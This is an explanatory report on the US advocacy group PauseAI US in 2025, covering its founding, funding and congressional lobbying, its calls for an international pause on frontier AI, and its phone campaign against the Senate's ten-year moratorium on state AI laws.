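# PauseAI US in 2025: lobbying, local groups and the fight over state AI laws

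## PauseAI US at the start of 2025: aims, staff and money

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded the group and leads it from Berkeley, California. In 2025 its three employees and their volunteers met lawmakers, prompted constituents to call and write to Congress, and built up local groups. They also fought a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed from that year's budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. It is hard to say how much such a small group contributed to that result, partly because most of the figures about PauseAI US come from the group itself.

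### A pause with no end date

The group targets frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train these systems on enormous quantities of data and only partly understand their inner workings. While a system is weaker than the people who use it, they can catch its mistakes and switch it off. The group worries about a system that outdoes people at planning, persuasion and most other things. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend, or to regain control if the goals turn out wrong, and there might be no second attempt. In its entry in Idealist's nonprofit directory, *PauseAI US*, the group concludes that nobody should build powerful AI systems "until we know how to keep them safe."

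The same entry cites surveys in which AI researchers estimated a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction from uncontrollable AI. These are opinions about an event without precedent, so the forecasters have no past record to check. The case for waiting does not depend on that estimate, though, and Elmore has said that she would still think this the most important issue in the world if the odds were lower.

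The group uses "pause" to mean a halt to frontier development, by treaty, until it can continue safely. It told the tax authorities that its purpose is an "indefinite" global pause lasting until people can be confident that the technology is safe for humanity, according to Lucidodata, a site that compiles nonprofit filings. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, Elmore adds a political condition, that "representative oversight" be in place first. Neither statement includes a test for safety or names who would apply it. Without such a test, an indefinite pause is in practice a ban that lasts until governments agree to lift it.

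PauseAI US wants a treaty because a halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Felix De Simone, the group's lobbyist, argues that an AI nobody can control would endanger everyone, no matter who built it, so the United States would gain nothing by building it before China. He cites nuclear non-proliferation agreements as a precedent and suggests tracking AI chips as one way to detect violations. The precedent is limited because the main non-proliferation treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a pause would bind the leading AI countries first.

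### From an open letter to an organisation

Elmore came to this from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. She organised for it at Harvard from 2014 to 2020 and then studied the welfare of wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elmore did not adopt the six-month limit, but she recalled in a comment on her newsletter that she took the word "pause" from the letter and that polls showing wide public agreement with the idea inspired her.

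Elmore worked alone at first. She wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024 that individual gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 had let her quit her job. She also received a grant from the funding programme Lightspeed. Joep Meindertsma had founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). His organisation, now PauseAI Global, shares a name and a demand with PauseAI US, but the two are separate legal entities. PauseAI US is slightly older on paper. PauseAI dates the US group's registration as a public-benefit corporation in California to January 24, 2024, and PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation to February 13.

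Elmore's reason for the legal separation is that American law regulates lobbying closely. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can deduct their gifts, but the charity may spend only a limited share of its money on influencing legislation. Elmore put the limit at roughly a fifth of spending for a group like hers, or about $60,000 on a budget of $300,000. She also applied to set up a sister organization, the PauseAI US Action Fund, under section 501(c)(4), which allows far more lobbying but gives donors no deduction.

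The two organisations also worked differently. When a donor on the funding platform Manifund asked which of them deserved his money, Elmore admitted her bias and recommended her own. She wrote that PauseAI Global had no full-time employees and relied on volunteer leaders, and that Meindertsma ran most of it while also running a company. She preferred to pay a few staff to direct volunteers in a fixed programme of protests and grassroots lobbying, which means getting members of the public to press their own lawmakers. She granted that PauseAI Global had the better website, the larger online community and the stronger social media presence. Although she was seeking money for her own group, the two did differ in design. PauseAI US was a national lobby with paid staff, and she described PauseAI Global's ideal role as an incubator for national groups.

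PauseAI US and PauseAI Global disagreed more sharply about tone. Elmore criticises individuals by name. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining the AI company Anthropic, she replied "Sellout," which the interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* called typical of her commentary. PauseAI Global rejects this approach on principle and disavows personal attacks in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. Around the start of September 2026, it withdrew its endorsement from the leadership of PauseAI US, telling supporters that it condemned attacks on people's character. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued at length about the decision in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Several thought the rule against attacking character was absurd, arguing that people's actions are good evidence of their character. One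 wrote that Elmore's hostility had made them wary of joining PauseAI's British branch.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they launched Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, and Elmore refused. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. Stop AI went on to protest against OpenAI, and Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. PauseAI US kept to lawful protest, which suits an organisation that also wants to meet congressional staff.

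PauseAI US has still been confused with other groups since the split. In April 2026, after an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reporters questioned Elmore about the suspect while she was on her way to a demonstration on Capitol Hill. He had posted on PauseAI's global chat server, but Elmore had no reason to think he had much to do with her group. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member.

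### Asking for more than Congress will give

Elmore thinks the group can do good even without the treaty. In her November 2024 funding appeal on Manifund, she wrote that most of its positive impact would probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as open to discussion. She argues that a stranger can immediately understand the demand to "wait until we know what we are doing", whereas technical proposals for making AI safe give ordinary people nothing to do. Protests put that demand in front of cameras. They also address what Elmore calls a "missing mood", since people reasonably ask why nobody is in the streets if companies are doing something so dangerous.

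In this account, public attention reaches elected officials, and volunteers reinforce it by contacting their own representatives. To an official who has heard a serious call to stop altogether, a bill that only requires safety tests will seem modest, and the official can support it with less political risk. That bill may pass even if no government ever signs a treaty. Elmore therefore thought her lobbying helped more cautious AI safety groups, because their requests would look reasonable beside hers.

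The last step in this reasoning is the weakest. Scholars of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for a bolder group making a milder one more acceptable. In the *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* discussion, one commenter reported a rough consensus among scholars that this works, but admitted having a low opinion of the field's standards and not having read into the literature. Another doubted that abrasive moral condemnation had done much for animal advocacy, where Elmore had her earlier experience. A bold group can also discredit milder ones, and the questions Elmore faced after the Altman attack show how easily people lump such groups together.

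There is also some tension in how the group describes itself. Elmore called its stance "moderate but firm" in her forum post, and the group claims on Idealist to speak for the 70% of Americans who want to pause AI. If that figure is roughly right, the public needs little persuading, and the group mainly has to change politicians' views. Lobbying would then matter more than protests, or at least be easier to test. A group that claims to shift the whole debate could count almost any AI safety law as a success, so lawmakers taking up the subject after the group contacted them would be much better evidence of its influence.

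### Three people and a programme

PauseAI US had three full-time staff at the start of 2025. Elmore, the executive director, set the strategy and raised all the money. De Simone, the organising director, had led an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago and worked on state environmental campaigns. He did the direct lobbying from Washington, presenting the group's position to lawmakers and their aides, and had begun visiting congressional offices in August 2024. He also ran online workshops in which members of the public wrote to officials. One series had supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models.

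Lee Green, the director of operations, had just joined. He had worked in consulting for more than twenty years and had supported over forty nonprofits and similar organisations. Elmore called the work he had to do "massive." The group needed better legal compliance and a website that could sign up and train volunteers, and Elmore wanted to hand over the administration that was keeping her from strategy and fundraising.

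In its Manifund appeal, PauseAI US promised that the first half of 2025 would include a protest every quarter, flyering and a local social event every month, and at least two lobbying events to educate the public. De Simone would also improve his relations with key congressional offices. The organisation planned a newsletter and an online chat server where people could get help starting a local group. This was a modest programme for an organisation that hoped to shift national opinion, but it was about what three people could manage.

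Other plans were more speculative. The group was working with Gabriel Weil on a California ballot measure to impose strict liability on AI developers, who would then owe compensation for harm even without proof of negligence. It hoped to serve as a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies. It also had contacts with SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, whose main concern was the use of performers' digital likenesses. The appeal included no plans for a fight over federal and state powers, but it did include organising calls to key offices when major news broke.

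### The money

When Elmore published the appeal, the group had money only until the end of 2024. The shortfall had surprised her. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risks, had made the group several early grants but then gave it nothing in its main round. She asked for $150,000 to reach the middle of 2025. That was about half her estimated yearly budget of just under $300,000, which included $260,000 for salaries, up to $15,000 for events and about $24,000 for running costs.

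She raised $100,000, enough for about four months at that rate. Manifund's *PauseAI US* lists a single gift of $90,000 from Greg Colbourn, who wrote on the site that he had given one bitcoin. Manifund acted as fiscal sponsor, receiving donations under its own charitable status for a 5% fee while the group waited for the tax authorities to recognise it as a charity, which they have since done.

The tax return for 2024, as summarised by Lucidodata, gives revenue of about $288,000 and expenses of about $249,000, a surplus of about $39,000. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, which draws on grantmakers' filings, records the $100,000 under 2024, although Elmore had raised it to pay for 2025. If the group booked it the same way, it would have ended 2024 about $61,000 short without that money. The return also lists no paid executives, which is odd given the planned salary bill of $260,000. Elmore wrote that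 she had given up pay when the group could not afford it and that it still owed her the money, so at least part of the planned bill may not have been paid that year.

Lucidodata's latest return is for 2024, so the figure for 2025 spending relies on Elmore's own account. At the end of 2025 she projected a 2026 budget of $440,000, which she said was in line with 2025. That would put 2025 spending about three quarters above the 2024 total and well above the $300,000 she had planned for. She set a goal of $1 million for 2026, to build a reserve and hire beyond the three staff.

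Elmore wrote in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy, a major AI safety grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, would not support PauseAI US "for political reasons," which she did not specify. Elsewhere in the post she described the group as a political organisation that many charitable funders exclude, which would be an ordinary reason to refuse. A year later, in a quarrel with effective altruists, she accused the funder of serving Anthropic's interests. Both explanations come only from Elmore, and the funder may simply have preferred other applicants.

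In the same post she said the group had no big funders. About a year later Elmore named the Future of Life Institute as a funder of both PauseAI US and PauseAI Global, without giving an amount, but insisted that the institute and her group were completely independent of each other. Goldman describes the institute as PauseAI's largest single funder, but the passage is about the organisation Meindertsma founded, so the description may not apply to the American group.

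Groups of this kind were often short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, judged them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Vael Gates founded a grassroots group and so is not a neutral source, but the accounts of PauseAI US fit the description. In its first year as a corporation, bitcoin from one man was worth nearly a third of its reported income.

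## Lobbying Congress and state governments

By November 2024, three months after he started lobbying in Washington, Felix De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices. He gave this figure on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to a possible donor who trusted the group to run protests but was less sure about its lobbying. He had approached members of both parties, especially those on the committees that handle science and technology. Over the next six months he planned to speak to more than 50 other offices and hold a series of briefings, each for dozens of congressional staff. The briefings would cover the risk of extinction, a pause as the solution, and the prospects for international coordination.

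His earlier lobbying had mostly been in the states. He met with about 60 state offices during campaigns for a clean energy bill in Massachusetts and a pollinator protection bill in California, and both bills passed despite industry opposition. A state legislature can pass such a bill by itself, but a treaty needs a president to negotiate it, foreign governments to agree and two thirds of the Senate to approve it. A sympathetic member of Congress can therefore do little more than call for one.

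### Counting the meetings

It is hard to tell how much of this plan De Simone carried out in 2025. On the donation site Every.org, PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers "to date". That figure was on the page by May 2026, and it includes meetings from 2024 and probably from the first months of 2026.

Those months included PauseCon, a lobbying conference in April 2026. Volunteers from 18 states attended, according to De Simone in *A future worth fighting for*, and each was supposed to meet the offices of their representative and both senators. If they all did, they visited at least 54 offices. Subtracting these and the original 16 from the total of 194 leaves 124 meetings in about seventeen months, an average of roughly 44 every six months. That is not far below what De Simone had planned, but he was counting new offices, and the total may include repeat meetings with the same offices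 and meetings that volunteers arranged in their home districts.

It is unclear whether the staff briefings took place, but the group did start the newsletter it had promised donors. De Simone had expected to spend much of the year explaining a treaty, but the issue titles listed by Reletter, a newsletter directory, suggest that the group's attention went to federal preemption of state AI laws. The August 2025 issue celebrated the defeat of the moratorium on those laws, and the December issue was about preemption again.

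Federal lobbying disclosures could have settled some of this, but there is no known filing by PauseAI US. It may not have had to file. In 2025 an organisation with its own lobbyist had to register only if it spent more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and the lobbyist spent at least a fifth of their time on it. The Center for AI Policy, another small group worried about catastrophic risk, reported $74,165 for the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, which tracks such filings. PauseAI US was spending about $110,000 a quarter in total.

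### The argument against a race

De Simone found that many offices had never heard that people might lose control of an advanced AI system. He saw this as an opportunity, because whoever explains a danger first can influence how an office thinks about it. He found staff more receptive than he had expected, occasionally even to a pause. This was his own impression, though, and may partly reflect the politeness congressional aides show most visitors. He named no office that had changed its position.

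He spent much of his time arguing that nobody would gain by beating China to an uncontrollable AI. He saw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as more like a "doomsday device" than a weapon. Two governments that both believe this can safely stop as long as the other does, but if only one believes it, the other will carry on.

The argument therefore depends on whether the builder would lose control. An official who thinks American engineers would probably keep control, and Chinese engineers might too, still has a reason to hurry. Another commenter on the forum expected the second Trump administration's emphasis on defence and competition with China to make lobbying for a pause harder. Elmore replied that this made it "all the more important" to be there, and that the group would keep protesting and lobbying whoever was in office.

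De Simone used arms control to show that rivals can agree to stop. Besides non-proliferation, he has cited the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground and the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. These two bans are better precedents for a pause than non-proliferation because the leading powers restrained themselves. They also show how much a treaty depends on verification and continued goodwill. Countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and the missile treaty provided for inspections on the ground. The United States still withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

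De Simone also told offices how inspectors might verify a pause, since training an AI model leaves no fallout to detect, as a nuclear test can. Developers train a frontier model on many thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. Governments could track where these chips go and look for data centres doing large training runs. Manufacturers could also build in a mechanism that reports what a chip is being used for. Verification gets harder if developers learn to train dangerous systems on far fewer chips, and chips already sold would lack the reporting mechanism.

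Opponents can easily make a halt sound like hostility to technology, so De Simone also presented a pause as "pro-safe innovation" and compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, where innovation continues under strict safety rules. In his 2026 speech he similarly asked listeners to imagine NASA launching crews on rockets it could not steer. The comparison is a better argument for regulation than for a pause. An aircraft maker can keep designing planes while the regulator assesses its last one, and it knows what standard the plane has to meet. PauseAI US wants development itself to stop and has set no such standard.

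### Why another lobbyist?

The possible donor's more basic objection was that other AI safety groups were already talking to Congress. The donor named the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety and Palisade, and asked what PauseAI US would add. Elmore answered that her group's authority came from grassroots support, whereas others relied on prestige or expensive lobbying. De Simone said the two Centers worked mostly on domestic regulation, while PauseAI US argued for international coordination and a treaty. He wasn't sure about Palisade.

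*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* describes how the Center campaigned mainly for a domestic licensing law, with independent auditors evaluating AI systems. The Center held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, about twice the PauseAI US total in a similar period. It still shut down without getting its law passed, so a count of meetings is weak evidence of influence.

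De Simone's distinction became less clear during 2025. ControlAI, another advocacy group, says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the need to prohibit superintelligence globally. PauseAI US was also broadening its demands. In April, De Simone advertised for volunteers in *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* (2025) and said the group wanted federal and state safeguards as well as a treaty. By the end of the year, Elmore's answer about grassroots support was better than De Simone's.

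De Simone also worried that if groups like his stayed away, Congress would be left to those who wanted to race China. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 3,570 lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Most of these AI lobbyists represented corporate interests. One more lobbyist could not match their volume, so De Simone's best chance was with offices that had not heard his argument before.

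Bills with a similar aim did reach Congress in 2026. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning one. By late October, a citizens' petition, Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, asked both chambers to support a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt the most advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. There is no evidence that De Simone's meetings led to the bill. Sanders was also expected to have the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute brief his colleagues, so lawmakers could hear similar warnings from much better-known people.

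### California and New York

State politics gave volunteers more immediate things to ask for, since a state bill could need a vote or a signature within weeks, while a treaty might be many years away. In August, Axios (2025) noted that the states were busy with AI policy while Congress struggled to pass much.

PauseAI US had already lobbied state legislators in California in 2024, when De Simone's workshops had supporters call and email them during the hearings on SB 1047. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish transparency reports. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) presents the two bills as one story, but the 2024 calls deserve little credit for SB 53 becoming law, because they went to legislators and it was the governor who had blocked the earlier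 bill.

On June 17, 2025, shortly after the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, PauseAI US (2025) asked New Yorkers on Bluesky to phone Governor Kathy Hochul and tell her to sign it. The post said the bill would require the largest AI developers to have a safety plan. The version the legislature passed also required them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

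Hochul signed the act in December (Future of Life Institute, *Wrapping up 2025*, 2025), after negotiating amendments that reduced the fines and brought the law closer to California's. PauseAI US did not say how many people had called her. Six months passed between its appeal and her signature, and the act had many other supporters, so the group's contribution cannot be isolated. The signing is also not good evidence for Elmore's theory that a radical demand makes milder laws look reasonable, because PauseAI US was asking Hochul to sign a moderate bill.

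The strict-liability ballot measure would have bypassed both the legislature and the governor. PauseAI US and Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wanted to put it to Californians in 2026 as a new version of SB 1047. In its funding appeal, PauseAI US (2024) said the two were still looking for funders and that by mid-2025 the initiative would have "progressed as far as it can". Money was the obvious difficulty, because supporters needed about 547,000 valid signatures to put a new statute on the ballot, and campaigns usually pay millions of dollars to collect that many. It is unclear what happened to the plan, but the group's more recent account of its main programmes does not mention it.

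### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, but the law doesn't set a percentage. A charity can choose the expenditure test instead by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under that test, its lobbying budget may be up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, plus lower percentages of any spending above that. At most a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying.

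A group that spends $440,000 a year, about what Elmore's figures imply for 2025, may spend up to $88,000 on lobbying if all of its spending counts as charitable. The whole $88,000 can go to direct lobbying, but no more than $22,000 can go to grassroots lobbying. If the group spent $100,000 on direct lobbying alone, it would owe a 25% tax on the $12,000 excess, or $3,000. A group that goes far over the limits across several years can lose its tax exemption.

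Public information doesn't show whether PauseAI US has chosen this test. Elmore probably had it in mind, though, because her estimate of the group's limit exactly matches the one this test gives.

A single full-time lobbyist on average pay would bring the group close to its limit, since the three salaries in its late 2024 budget averaged about $87,000. But much of what De Simone did probably falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. A conversation with a lawmaker or an aide counts as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a position on it. Asking a senator to vote against the moratorium would count, but a general briefing on extinction risk would not. The IRS rules treat a treaty as legislation only once the president's representative has begun negotiating it, so De Simone could argue for a future AI treaty while adding little toward the limit.

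An appeal to the public counts as grassroots lobbying if it refers to specific legislation, takes a position on it and urges people to act. The RAISE Act post did all three. An online class such as PauseAI US's *Nationwide Action Workshop*, which taught people how to contact Congress about AI safety, would not count if it named no bill or specific proposal. Asking voters to approve a ballot measure is direct lobbying, because the voters are the lawmakers.

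The rules are also looser when a charity writes to its own members, who can include anyone giving more than a token amount of money or time. Asking members to contact their lawmakers about a bill counts as direct lobbying, which has the larger limit, while asking them to get other people to call counts as grassroots lobbying. PauseAI US therefore had a financial reason to turn casual supporters into regular volunteers.

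The limits apply to spending, so a small grassroots allowance can still pay for a lot of calls. In July 2025 the group was tracking calls through an online form and trying to raise $10,000 for two years of software that would connect people to their representatives and log the calls automatically. Even if it used the software only for grassroots lobbying, it would spend $5,000 a year, less than a quarter of the $22,000. Volunteers' time on the phone does not count towards either limit because the charity doesn't pay for it.

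## The campaign against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, May to July 2025

PauseAI US had its biggest chance to mobilize callers in May 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. By the day after the ban cleared its first committee, the group was asking supporters to phone the Senate.

### What the ban would have covered

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems and use more AI. Subsection (c), the moratorium, barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper. States could still pass such laws, but they could not enforce new or existing ones during that time.

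The ban did not apply to laws that promoted AI, and the House later exempted laws with criminal penalties. Some supporters said it also spared general laws that apply to AI as they do to everything else. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found nothing in the ban's text to support this.

Estimates of how many laws were at risk vary, partly because the term "automated decision systems" can cover so much. Public Citizen counted at least 200, ranging from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number at nearly 100. Lawmakers in 45 states had also considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to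 cut off states AI regulations* (2025). New York's RAISE Act was one of the bills at risk. If the ban had become law, New York would have been unable to enforce the act even if Governor Hochul had signed it.

### One national standard or none

Supporters of the ban wanted one national market with one set of rules because companies sell AI products across the country. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, that he could hardly imagine how to comply with "50 different sets of regulation." A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued in a June 9 letter, quoted by CFO Dive, that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most because they lack the resources to work through them.

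Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy researchers, added that a costly patchwork of laws would hold American companies back just as competition with China was intensifying. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee* quotes them alongside a spokesman for Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who also supported a moratorium. The ban's other backers included Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios.

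These are arguments for a national standard, but the bill did not contain one. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee responsible for the ban, came close to admitting this. "We know we have to have a national standard," he said, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), but he could only hope Congress would agree on one.

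Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone focused on this gap in their appeal to supporters, *[urgent] Americans* (2025). They wrote that stopping the states might be acceptable "if we could trust Congress to meaningfully regulate it instead", but they did not trust Congress to do so. In the discussion below the appeal, Elmore pointed out that a federal AI law could override state laws, so there was no need to remove them first. She compared the ban to preemption in animal welfare, which she said farming and pesticide lobbies favour because they have more influence over Congress than over the states.

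Elmore's argument works well against the demand for a single standard. It works less well against the complaint about costs, since companies would have to comply with the state laws until Congress acted. Supporters of the ban also thought it would help Congress write a national framework, but it could easily have made that harder, because companies with no state rules to escape would have had less reason to want a federal law.

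Most other opponents talked about harms that were already happening. On May 19 more than 130 groups sent House members a letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which described chatbots having sexual conversations with children, biased healthcare decisions and fake sexual images of women and girls. They mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons only briefly. The groups also warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public." That became an exaggeration once the House exempted criminal laws, but the coalition repeated it to the Senate in June.

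### Phoning the Senate

On May 14, Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried to remove the ban and lost by 29 votes to 24. The committee then approved its part of the budget bill by 30 to 24. Elmore and De Simone's appeal was on the Effective Altruism Forum and Bluesky by May 15.

PauseAI US asked people to start by calling and emailing their own two senators, which it estimated would take five minutes. It then asked them to contact members of the Senate Budget Committee, which they could do as concerned citizens even if they lived in another state. The last targets were Majority Leader John Thune, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and the Budget Committee's chairman, Lindsey Graham. The group asked supporters to call their senators every day until the provision was removed.

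In the short script, the caller gave a name and state and said that leading experts warned AI could cause "mass harm within the next few years." The caller then said that the ban would stop states from protecting people for a decade without putting any federal safeguards in place, and that it broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of certain budget bills. Finally, the caller asked the senator to speak out and raise a formal objection.

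One commenter on the forum thought this last part was a mistake, because House Republicans already knew about the Byrd Rule and had prepared an argument that the ban protected the investment in federal computer systems. The commenter argued that daily calls about procedure might not change any minds, while objections to the ban itself could appeal even to conservatives who cared about states' rights. Elmore said the group was asking people to oppose the ban because of its content. The script did object to the ban's content, but its only specific request was procedural.

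The same commenter mentioned that anyone could email a statement for the record of the House Budget Committee's meeting. PauseAI US took up the idea on May 17, and on May 19 it posted a last reminder about an hour before the 5 p.m. deadline. The committee had already voted late on May 18 to send the bill forward, so comments written in response to the reminder could go on the record but could not affect that vote.

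Also on May 19, four days into PauseAI US's campaign, forecasters consulted by Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, put the chance of a ten-year ban becoming law by the end of 2025 at 28%, with individual estimates from 25% to 30%. A commenter who posted the forecast under the appeal called it "concerningly high."

The House passed the whole budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. On May 27 PauseAI US reposted its appeal with the words "Keep calling!"

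### How the ban got past the Byrd Rule

Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because opponents can otherwise keep the debate going. Budget reconciliation avoids this by letting a budget bill pass with a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so reconciliation was their best chance of passing the ban without Democratic votes.

The Byrd Rule limits what the majority can pass this way. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change cannot be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision that changes neither can stay in the bill if it is a necessary condition of one that does. Any senator can object that a provision breaks the rule, and if the presiding officer agrees, overturning the decision takes 60 votes. In practice the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, hears both parties in advance, and the majority normally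 removes whatever she advises against.

The script's claim was probably right about the House version. Weil argued that nobody could seriously call a nationwide ban a necessary condition of updating one department's computers. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase, which would have affected the federal budget much more directly. Weil was not neutral, since he was the law professor working with PauseAI US on its California ballot measure, but the 2021 precedent supports his argument.

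The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, reviewed a different version, which Cruz's committee released on June 5. It made the ban a condition of a federal grant. The bill would add $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which already had $42.45 billion to extend internet access. A state that wanted a share of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

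The revision brought the ban within the Byrd rule's exception for necessary conditions. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be a valid condition of a grant. MacDonough cleared the revised version on the weekend of June 21.

Senate parliamentarian Elizabeth MacDonough soon reopened her review. Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake, but Democrats and other readers thought the text could put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. Arnold and Bullock agreed that a court would probably read it that way. They also thought the provision would let AI companies sue to block state laws, although the companies had no part in the grant. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that MacDonough would allow the provision if its conditions applied only to the new money (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian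 approves revised state AI pause* (2025)).

That made the ban much easier to refuse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* noted that $500 million split evenly among the 50 states is $10 million each, which a state might well have given up to keep its AI laws.

By the end of June, anyone still using the May script would have been making a claim that the parliamentarian had rejected for the new text, so the commenter's advice had been sound. But the Byrd Rule hurt the ban in another way, by pushing Cruz to attach it to broadband money. Some Republicans disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The phone calls contributed little to this, because Cruz had to satisfy the rule whether or not anyone called.

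### The deal with Blackburn and the 99–1 vote

If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the critics Cruz needed to win over. Her state, home of the country music industry, has a law called the ELVIS Act that restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without permission.

Over the weekend of June 28 they agreed on a compromise that would shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt certain laws, including some that protected children and performers. Critics objected that the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

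Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday evening, June 30. She said the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She added that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. Elmore had similarly argued that the ban would leave nothing in place of state law, but Blackburn was worried about children and musicians, not human extinction. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was reportedly among those who contacted her before she changed her mind.

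She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1, during an all-night session on the budget bill. Cruz himself voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. He opposed the entire budget bill, so his vote is weak evidence that he wanted to keep the ban.

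Far fewer senators opposed preemption than the count suggests. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it, and even Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written by a supporter of the ban, attributes the result to an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the wider bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, also pointed to how it was drafted to fit the reconciliation rules. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, supporters probably saw little point in going on record for an unpopular measure that was about to lose.

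The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4. Guthrie promised to keep trying, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Supporters returned to preemption later in the year through the annual defence bill (the NDAA) and a December executive order.

### Five calls per senator

PauseAI US headlined its August newsletter "AI Preemption Defeated! A tale of grassroots victory." In a July fundraising appeal, the group said it had inspired over a thousand calls to lawmakers, 500 of them "toward successfully preventing AI regulation preemption." It counted only calls that people reported through its online form, so the real number may be higher.

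The campaign lasted 47 days, from May 15 to July 1, so 500 calls works out at about eleven a day, or five per senator over the whole period. If the calls were spread evenly, senators' offices may barely have noticed them. A few dozen from Tennessee to Blackburn's office would have been more useful, but the total does not show where the calls went. The appeal did not single out Blackburn or Cruz, and neither sat on the Budget Committee, so it did not ask supporters outside Tennessee and Texas to call them.

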